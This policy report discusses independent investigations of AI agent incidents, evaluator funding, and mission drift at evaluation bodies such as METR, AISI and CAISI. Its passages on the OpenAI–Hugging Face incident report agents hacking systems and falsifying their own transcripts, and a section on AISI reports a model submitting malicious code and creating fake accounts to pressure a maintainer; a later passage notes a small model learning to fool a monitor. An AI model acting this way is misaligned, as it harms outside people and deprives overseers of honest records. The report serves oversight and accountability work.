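The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes how the researchers would investigate. They would first establish which models were involved, what safeguards were running, and whether the agents had deceived people or worked together. Then they would look for the cause in the models' training, which would require them to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, so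 it suggested that narrower inquiries could establish the basic facts first. Hugging Face had taken a similar approach, giving a cautious first notice on July 16 and a detailed reconstruction on July 27, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

OpenAI agreed to a narrow inquiry the day after METR's proposal. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) lists the inquiry's seven questions. Six resembled questions from METR's proposal, and OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement left out some of the questions that matter most for preventing another incident: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents might have done something worse, and how training had produced it. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards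 and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

News of the German website came nine days after METR's report. If OpenAI officials had known about the website for weeks, they probably knew while METR was still working. If METR had been examining wider patterns, it would have had a reason to ask them.

Two METR staff and a Redwood researcher on contract started work at OpenAI's offices the same evening that METR reached an agreement. They had planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in total. METR took no fee and used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits.

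Publication took another three and a half weeks after the first visit. METR spent roughly nine days of that time waiting for OpenAI's comments and redactions on successive drafts. The rest of the delay improved the report. By OpenAI's estimate, the transcripts from the first two visits covered only about 30% of the relevant activity, and those from the third covered more than 90%. METR learned only on the third visit that some agents had falsified small parts of their own transcripts. An early report would therefore have missed important evidence on one of the seven questions, whether agents had tried to conceal their actions. A short public notice in the first week, marked as provisional, could have given people the basic facts without rushing the full report.

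Some evidence may have changed before METR arrived. OpenAI copied the agents' main message board on July 20, when agents already had enough control over the system holding it that they could probably have deleted messages. METR thinks the record is unlikely to have changed much as a result, but can't rule it out. OpenAI had also locked away the main model involved as a sensible precaution, so METR couldn't run it to see whether it would behave the same way again.

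The investigators had far more material than three people could read, so they relied on AI agents to analyse it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they would have struggled to tell if the model was misleading them. An emergency team should be able to use a different developer's model, or run an open one on the premises. Hugging Face used open models for its forensic work.

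METR also worried that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators. It admits that this affected judgement calls in the drafting and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions.

### What Congress could find out

Members of Congress wanted more information than METR had been able to see. A letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had dictated the terms and allowed data from only a single week. METR's account largely supports this. The agreed period began on June 26, but almost all the data came from July 7 to July 13. Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley, who opened an inquiry, complained that OpenAI had redacted many important details from its own report.

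OpenAI didn't release the logs that Representative Greg Casar had requested, and instead referred him to published material that included METR's report. A developer can therefore use a narrow outside inquiry to deflect requests for the underlying evidence, even if the investigators did their work well.

On September 30, METR's president, Chris Painter, told Hawley's Senate subcommittee that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information" about what AI systems had actually done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reported that, according to Hawley, Altman declined to appear. The senators could question Painter about the evidence OpenAI had shared, but they could not question Altman, who could have told them about the rest.

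### When the evaluator causes the incident

In July 2026, AISI was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI had run the test with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. AISI says no harm resulted.

AISI investigated its own incident, publishing an incident report by late August and *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* in October 2026. In replays, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Anthropic published its own assessment the same month and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". This criticism is credible because Anthropic had reason to blame the test instead.

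The replays are useful evidence about the model, but people also need to know whether AISI should have allowed internet access. AISI and the ministers responsible for it have a stake in the answer. METR is not an ideal investigator either, because it has received money from AISI and lists it as a partner.

International aviation rules offer a way around this problem. The country where a plane crashes normally investigates, but it can hand the investigation to another country. Ukraine did so in 2014, after a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over its territory. The Dutch Safety Board took over and later criticised Ukraine for not closing its airspace. Britain could make a similar arrangement with the EU AI Office before AISI has another incident.

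*Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) gives details of the two security incidents that METR disclosed in August. In March, attackers stole a key and used about $600,000 worth of computing credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice, partly because a developer had provided the credits for free and the key had no spending limit. In May, an independent researcher found a flaw that exposed unpublished data, including some that came from sensitive models and that METR had put in the wrong database. METR believes that the attackers who were probing its systems at the time never found the flaw.

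METR's security consultant, Calif, checked METR's findings on the March theft and made its own assessment. This was a proportionate response to a limited theft, but METR had chosen the firm that checked its work, and presumably paid it. The same objection applies to this arrangement as to developers choosing and paying their evaluators. METR also let several AI companies read the disclosure before publication and made minor wording changes. It published the disclosure on August 31, about five months after the theft.

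METR has also searched its own evaluations for agents that hacked outsiders, and reported in August that it had found no evidence of any. If it does find a serious case, an investigator chosen by neither METR nor the model's developer should lead the investigation. An accrediting body could keep a list of investigators for this purpose.

### How the NTSB investigates a crash

On July 30, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a letter calling for an investigation of the Hugging Face incident with help from independent auditors. Arnold and Llerena, two legal experts quoted by Common Dreams, pointed out that no American agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate. They proposed a federal body that could compel evidence and work with groups like METR.

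The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does this for transport. It investigates American air crashes and serious accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines.

The NTSB has a budget of about $140 million a year, which pays for roughly 400 staff whether or not there is an accident. When one happens, it doesn't have to raise money or ask an airline to pay.

Specialists take turns on a duty team that is on call 24 hours a day. When a UPS cargo plane crashed in Louisville, Kentucky, during a government shutdown in November 2025, the team reached the site the next day.

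Federal rules require an airline to report a serious accident immediately and to preserve the wreckage, recorders and records. The NTSB can enter the site uninvited, inspect and test what it finds, and demand documents and testimony.

The NTSB also makes companies parties to the investigation. The airline and the manufacturer supply engineers, who work under the NTSB's direction, but may not send lawyers or insurers. Investigators get help from people who know the aircraft well, and companies can act on what they learn. Within three days of the Louisville crash, Boeing recommended grounding the type of plane involved. In return, parties may not release information without permission. In 2024, the NTSB cut off Boeing's access to information about another investigation after the company discussed it with journalists.

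The NTSB separates its findings from blame. It determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, but can't fine anybody. Courts can't admit its final report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, though they can admit investigators' factual reports. It usually publishes a preliminary report within about 30 days (16 for the Louisville crash) and a final one after a year or two, and it can issue urgent recommendations at any time.

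### What AI evaluators could copy now

| NTSB practice | Possible by agreement | Needs a law |
|---|---|---|
| Standing budget | Evaluators set aside unrestricted money | Compulsory contributions |
| Duty team | Evaluators share an on-call rota | – |
| Immediate notice | Developers promise to report suspected incidents within a day | A duty on developers that won't sign |
| Preserved evidence | Developers promise to freeze logs and keep the models | Penalties for destroying evidence |
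| Entry | Both sides sign access terms in advance | Power to enter and demand records |
| Companies as parties | Developers lend staff under the investigator's direction | Power to exclude a company and still get its records |
| Findings apart from blame | Investigators report causes without judging liability | Limits on using reports in court |

Much of the preparation can be done without legislation. One easy improvement would be a common standard for logs. The law requires aircraft to carry recorders, but the transcripts METR received didn't include the time of each action, so METR had to estimate it. Its method was usually accurate to within seconds in tests, but in one case it was off by about nine hours.

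Protecting developers in court is harder. A developer that expects lawyers to quote an outside report has a reason not to invite investigators. The day before the Senate hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit", Liu reported. A rule like the NTSB's wouldn't have helped OpenAI, because that rule covers lawsuits for damages and this group wants a court order. A broader rule would make cooperation safer for developers but could make it harder for victims to prove their case. Letting courts see the facts but not the investigators' conclusions would be a reasonable compromise.

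### The cost of a reserve team

An AI evaluation body could keep six investigators ready, enough for two teams the size of the one that went to OpenAI. The table is based on four incidents a year, each with the same computing bill as METR's inquiry. The other figures are illustrative.

| Item | Calculation | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators | 6 × $400,000 | $2.4 million |
| A lawyer and a security specialist | 2 × $400,000 | $0.8 million |
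| Computing | 4 × $400,000 | $1.6 million |
| Travel and secure equipment | – | $0.2 million |
| Total | | $5.0 million |

This would take 14% of METR's income if donors paid its $71 million in commitments over two years, or 5% of a $100 million levy. The team would still cost $3.4 million in a year without incidents.

If each inquiry occupied three people for four weeks, the four inquiries would take up 48 person-weeks. Six investigators working 46 weeks a year have 276 person-weeks, so emergencies would fill about 17% of their time. They could spend the rest running drills, improving logging standards or doing research that can wait. But a consultancy would want to bill clients for those hours, and a donor or finance ministry might see them as waste. The team would also have been too small for the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI all had incidents to explain within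 a few weeks. Evaluators could agree in advance to lend one another staff, as METR and Redwood did.

The reserve team would have to hand longer inquiries to other researchers after the first month. If it spent three months tracing a behaviour back to its cause in training, it might not be free for the next emergency.

### Which funding model is fastest

| Model | Can a team start the same day? | How it gets in | Who controls a public warning |
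|---|---|---|---|
| Donors | Yes, with unrestricted money and spare staff | By invitation | The evaluator, within the developer's terms |
| Developer pays | Yes, with a contract already in place | By contract | Usually the developer |
| Pooled fund or levy | Only if the fund has a reserve and a duty evaluator | By invitation, unless the law grants access | The evaluator or the fund |
| State | Yes, with its own staff | By legal power in the EU, by consent in Britain and the US | The government |

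The developer-paid model is probably the quickest way to get technical help. CrowdStrike, a commercial security firm, worked with OpenAI from the early days of its response (OpenAI, 2026), whereas METR started nine days after OpenAI recognised its agents. But a firm hired to help contain an attack usually reports to its client and can't warn the public without the client's permission.

A pooled fund could be the slowest to respond if it had to invite bids after each incident. With a protected reserve and an evaluator already on duty, it could respond as quickly as a donor-funded body. The state has the best claim to the power to preserve evidence and compel answers, but the EU AI Office might lose time if it had to find outside experts first.

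In the Hugging Face case, METR needed an agreement before it could start, and, as Platformer noted, OpenAI was under no obligation to let anyone in. Money was not the obvious cause of delay, because METR could start on the day it reached the agreement. OpenAI had begun investigating the compromise of its own systems on July 19, before it knew of any connection to Hugging Face. If it had already promised to notify METR within a day of suspecting a serious incident, and had agreed access terms in advance, METR could have started by July 20 instead of July 29. OpenAI has since announced plans to centralise its incident response, which would at least give evaluators one team to call.

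## Mission drift

An evaluation body that responds to one emergency after another may gradually become an investigation agency without anyone deciding that it should. Its managers would have had a good reason for each response. Because drift often consists of sensible decisions like these, a test for it shouldn't depend on anyone's motives.

### A test for drift

Three questions usually settle the matter:

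1. How much of the body's staff time, money and published work goes to its founding purpose, compared with when it started?
2. Who decided on the change, and did they have the authority?
3. Did they announce it at the time, and accurately?

| Share going to the founding purpose | Decision and announcement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Steady, even if methods have changed | – | Adaptation |
| Much lower | People with authority decided and said so | Open revision |
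| Much lower | Nobody decided, or nobody told outsiders | Drift |

Whether a change counts as mission drift doesn't determine whether it is good. A minister could openly turn an evaluator into a marketing office, and a drifting body could end up doing more useful work. But an open revision at least gives parliament, donors and staff a chance to object.

The percentage of staff who test models can be misleading when an evaluator grows. Suppose an evaluator has 20 staff, all testing models, and starts selling a monitoring tool. Four years later it has 60 staff, of whom 24 test models. The share of staff who test models has fallen from 100% to 40%, but there are four more testers. Both figures matter, because the managers now have more testers but also a product to manage.

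Founders can also describe a purpose so broadly that nothing could depart from it. The British institute's original mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI, which would cover almost any research on the subject. The founders' list of planned work is a better baseline for measuring drift.

### The British institute's new name

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed four areas for early evaluations: abilities that could help an attacker, effects on society, the security of AI systems, and loss of control. Effects on society included biased outputs and systemic discrimination. Ministers left the institute free to adjust its activities within its mission.

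On February 14, 2025, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle also promised that its work "won't change", which would be consistent with that plan only if the institute had been doing very little on bias.

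Its publications suggest this was the case. The AI Security Institute lists 25 blog posts from February 2024 until the renaming, and 72 from then until late October 2026. The table sorts them by main subject, judged from their titles and summaries. Most of the others concern testing methods, safeguards or the institute's own news.

| Main subject | Before the renaming | After |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control, including alignment and oversight | 2 (8%) | 18 (25%) |
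| Cyberattacks and cybercrime | 1 (4%) | 10 (14%) |
| Effects on people and society | 2 (8%) | 7 (10%) |
| Bias or discrimination | 0 | 0 |

This is a rough measure because many early posts were announcements from a new organisation, and a post may represent anything from a week's work to a year's. The institute's overall budget doesn't show how much it spends on each subject either. Still, work on cyberattacks clearly didn't crowd out work on losing control of AI, which grew even though Kyle's announcement had left it off the list of examples. Ten days later, a ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025) acknowledged that risks might come "from the models themselves".

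Critics expected the institute's work to narrow. UKAuthority reported that Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, was disappointed by what he saw as a pivot from safety to national security. AI Now, an American research institute, objected to the new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. The critics were partly right. The founding plan had promised work on discrimination, but the institute no longer looks into unfair treatment by biased models. It does still study how AI affects people, and has published a study of AI persuasion with more than 76,000 participants.

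Kyle had the authority to make the change, announced it immediately, and wrote to the Commons science committee about it ten days later (Kyle, 2025). The revision was therefore open and fairly small. Its weak point was the promise that the work wouldn't change. In December, Beaumont (2025) wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that the institute had "shifted to a clearer, more focused remit". Kyle could simply have said that the institute was dropping one of its planned subjects.

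The move to the Cabinet Office in July 2026 may carry a greater risk of drift. The Institute for Government, a think tank, warned that moving the science ministry's responsibilities around would cause uncertainty and a loss of focus. The Cabinet Office also has to get civil servants to use more AI. It could borrow the evaluation institute's experts for that a few days at a time, and nobody would think to announce such short loans.

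### The American institute's new remit

The American institute changed more. In May 2024, NIST gave it two principles: beneficial AI depends on safety, and safety depends on science. Its scope covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights, according to ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024).

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced CAISI, the replacement for the US AI Safety Institute, on June 3, 2025. Under the new remit, set out in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the centre would still test AI models but would concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The remit left out individual rights and didn't mention loss of control. The centre's new tasks were to look for back doors and foreign influence in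 adversaries' AI systems, assess the state of international competition, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed this as the same core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation and speed. Carvao described the remit more accurately. An evaluator that also has to protect American companies from foreign regulators has a reason not to publish findings those regulators could use.

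MacKenzie had a point about the day-to-day testing, which continued. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the centre announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The centre had also renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the new directives.

In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly reported on tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, but the centre's output in autumn 2026 mostly helps other people run tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes Scale AI's benchmark of chemistry risks, and in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) the centre asks for comments on draft guidance. Both could be useful, but the public cannot learn from either how dangerous a particular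 American model is.

Lutnick's change was an open revision, but in June 2026 officials reportedly ordered a pause in public reports on models without announcing it. The public learned of the pause from unnamed sources in the press, and according to ABC News, Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. Under the test, the pause counts as drift because nobody told outsiders, even though somebody evidently decided on it. A concealed decision is arguably worse than ordinary drift, since the people responsible knew what they were changing.

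### Evaluators that become businesses

LMArena, since renamed Arena, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Its users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the votes produce a ranking. In April 2025 the founders announced that they were forming a company to raise money to improve the service, and promised to keep the rankings neutral. A month later they raised $100 million. The lead investors included Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that also had stakes in OpenAI and xAI. In September the company began selling evaluations to developers, and by the end of the year its annualised sales were about $30 million.

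The founders had the authority to make the change and announced it, so this too was an open revision. But the company now sells services to businesses whose models it ranks, which creates a conflict of interest that its promise of neutrality doesn't remove.

The best-known problem with the rankings, private testing, began before the company existed. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, published in the same month as the founders' announcement, researchers from Cohere and several universities found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of a model before releasing Llama 4. LMArena disputed parts of the analysis. Private testing helps a developer even if every version is equally good. If chance scatters their scores with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 will on average score about 20 points too high. This was allowed when the rankings were still a university project, so remaining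 one would not have been enough to keep them fair.

Apollo Research also began in 2023, as a project hosted by the charity Rethink Priorities. It planned to combine interpretability with tests of how models behave. Two co-founders later left for Goodfire, and Apollo now concentrates on scheming and on monitoring AI agents, including through its product, Watcher. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, has argued that tools that companies will buy to supervise today's agents can also help with more dangerous ones later.

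That is a reasonable argument, and Apollo has been open about Watcher. But outsiders also need to know how much staff time the product takes. Apollo would be a research organisation that also sells software if Watcher took a fifth of staff time, but outsiders should think of it mainly as a software company if the share were four-fifths, even if it still published good research. Apollo could settle the question by publishing this share each year.

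In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht goes further and suggests that governments and civil society should hire commercial evaluators with no political mission. Some donors now fund both evaluators and groups that lobby for compulsory evaluation, so opponents can accuse the lobbyists of creating work for evaluators with the same backers. Commercial evaluators would have no mission to drift from, but they could still adapt to what their customers want, so the proposal works only if those customers aren't mainly AI developers.

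### METR's change of role

METR once said its mission was to develop scientific methods for assessing catastrophic risks from autonomous AI. It now says its mission is to "discover and publish evidence" about what AI systems can do, the risks they pose, and how well the safeguards work. The emphasis has moved from developing measurements to reporting results about particular companies.

METR told its donors about its move into risk assessment as it happened. In its progress report for September to November 2025, METR called risk assessment a "new workstream", alongside its existing work on capabilities and monitoring. It would assess each company as a whole and combine the results into a verdict on the industry. METR said its evaluation of GPT-5 had inspired the idea.

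According to the report, METR thought each of the three workstreams could use about $5 million in 2026, so two-thirds of the request was for research into capabilities and monitoring. This was what METR hoped to raise, and its actual spending may have been different. The six people it sent to Anthropic in October 2026 were about a quarter of its roughly 25 technical employees. Even if another six were working on other companies and on incidents, about half would be left for research.

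METR has also continued to publish the kind of research it began with. For example, it found that a model with 8 billion parameters could learn to fool a monitor built on GPT-4o, which is probably many times larger. A reviewer who didn't know this would trust a developer's monitoring too readily. METR's company assessments therefore depend on this kind of research, and the change looks much more like growth than drift.

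METR could have been more open about the change to its mission statement. A footnote on its website notes a minor edit to a list of examples, but the page doesn't mention that the mission has changed. Early on, METR had said that whether it expanded into outside evaluation would depend partly on whether it could hire the right people without detracting from its research. That factor deserves the most attention, because a team inside a developer will always have an urgent question to answer, whereas research can usually wait another month.

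### Has evaluation come to serve the developers?

Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, think the whole field has drifted. In their view, evaluation was supposed to restrain AI companies and has ended up helping them. Their argument has four premises:

1. Evaluation can restrain developers only if a law stops them from building or releasing systems that prove dangerous, and there is no such law.
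2. Money and talented people go into evaluation that could have gone into campaigning for that law.
3. Evaluation reverses the burden of proof. Developers carry on until an outsider shows that a system is dangerous, when they should have to show that it is safe.
4. Evaluators need the developers' consent and belong to the same social circle, so they avoid confronting them.

They conclude that the companies get free testing and a reputation for openness while giving up almost nothing, and that donors should put their money elsewhere.

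The claim about the law is out of date in Europe, where the Commission can now restrict a dangerous model. It remains broadly true in the United States, where a developer can usually release a model whatever an evaluator finds. Apollo's early plan assumed that regulations would require outside audits and action after worrying results. Leicht adds that people learn to ignore evaluations that have no consequences. If a developer releases a model despite alarming results and it causes no disaster, sceptics will cite it the next time an evaluator gives a warning.

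As a remedy, Leicht proposes that evaluators, or somebody else, turn the results into a recommendation, from "don't release" to "release without limits". They would also state whether they are worried about the present model or the direction of progress. METR came close to this in its November 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, where it judged present danger and early warning signs separately.

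Nobody can say whether donors would have paid for a campaign if evaluators hadn't existed. But existing evaluators make a law easier to write, because legislators can require a practice that already works, and METR's investigation gave the Senate evidence to discuss. American drug regulation also grew in stages, with Congress requiring evidence of safety in 1938 and of effectiveness in 1962. Each of those laws followed a disaster, so the precedent is only partly encouraging.

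The complaint about the burden of proof is a good objection to ordinary capability tests, because a reassuring result may only mean that the evaluators didn't try hard enough. It is a weaker objection to reviews of a developer's risk report, where the developer has to make the case for safety. METR found in May 2026 that part of Anthropic's case was inadequate, but there was no penalty for failing.

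As for evaluators' dependence on developers, METR has admitted to softening minor parts of a report. The campaigners also accuse evaluators of keeping quiet about the possibility of human extinction. METR's website still avoids the word "extinction", but it warns that humanity could lose control of AI systems and gives this as the reason for METR's work.

The argument therefore shows that evaluation without consequences achieves much less than it should, but not that ending evaluation would help. Without evaluation, METR's criticisms of Anthropic would have gone unpublished, and Congress would be no closer to passing a ban. Some of the help that developers receive also protects the public. Beaumont reports that AISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological risks exposed dozens of vulnerabilities, and it would be perverse to leave them open to avoid helping the companies. Evaluators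 could best answer the campaigners by publishing a yearly list of their findings and what each developer changed as a result.

### Ways to protect a mission

| Protection | How it works | Who enforces it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charitable purpose clause | The charity may work only for its stated purposes | A charity regulator, an attorney general or a court | The wording is so broad that almost anything fits |
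| Asset lock | Money and property may pass only to a similar body or to the community | A regulator or a court | Staff take their knowledge elsewhere |
| Public benefit charter | Directors must balance a public purpose against profit | Shareholders | Shareholders lose interest in the purpose |
| Trustee with a veto | The body can't be sold or change its purpose without the trustee's consent | The trustee | Gradual change never comes to a vote |
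| Fixed-term mandate | The body closes unless its legislature or funder renews it after a review | The legislature or funder | Renewal becomes a formality, or a way to punish unwelcome findings |
| Rival evaluators | Another body repeats the work or takes on what the first one neglects | Nobody | The rivals share donors, or need the same developer's consent |

OpenAI is the best-known test of whether a charitable purpose prevents mission drift, although it is a developer rather than an evaluator. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit that would work for humanity's benefit and not for private gain. In October 2025 it restructured its business as a public benefit corporation in which the charity held about a quarter of the shares. The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained concessions but did not block the change, and the charity kept the power to appoint the company's board. An evaluator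 with 30 staff would probably get far less attention from an attorney general.

Britain's community interest companies have a legal asset lock, and those that pay dividends to private shareholders can generally distribute no more than 35% of their profits. These rules suit a body that owns a building, but they would do less for METR, whose most valuable assets are people who could resign. They might have made a real difference to LMArena, because investors were paying partly for its name, its users and the votes it had collected.

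A public benefit charter is weaker protection against mission drift than it sounds. In Delaware, where many such companies register, only shareholders can sue directors for neglecting the public purpose, and they generally need at least 2% of the shares. Since 2020, an ordinary majority of shareholders has also been able to turn the company into a conventional one.

The news agency Reuters has a stronger arrangement. A separate company, whose directors act as trustees, holds a special share in Thomson Reuters that lets it outvote all other shareholders to protect the agency's independence and freedom from bias. A similar share could stop an AI developer from buying its own evaluator. To catch slower changes, the evaluator's rules could require the trustee company's consent whenever less than half of staff time went to the founding purpose, so that someone would have to justify the drift to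 the trustees.

The EU created its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, in 2004 for five years, extended its life several times and made it permanent only in 2019. Each extension forced politicians to reconsider what the agency was for, but specialists may be reluctant to join an employer that could close in two years. For AISI, a review by a parliamentary committee every five years, without automatic closure, would provide most of the benefit of a fixed term.

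A rival evaluator has already helped in one case, when the British institute kept publishing reports on American models after the American centre stopped. In September 2026, the British institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked software supply chains in simulations more often than the company's earlier models had. An evaluator can test any model on sale, but it needs the developer's agreement to test an unreleased one.
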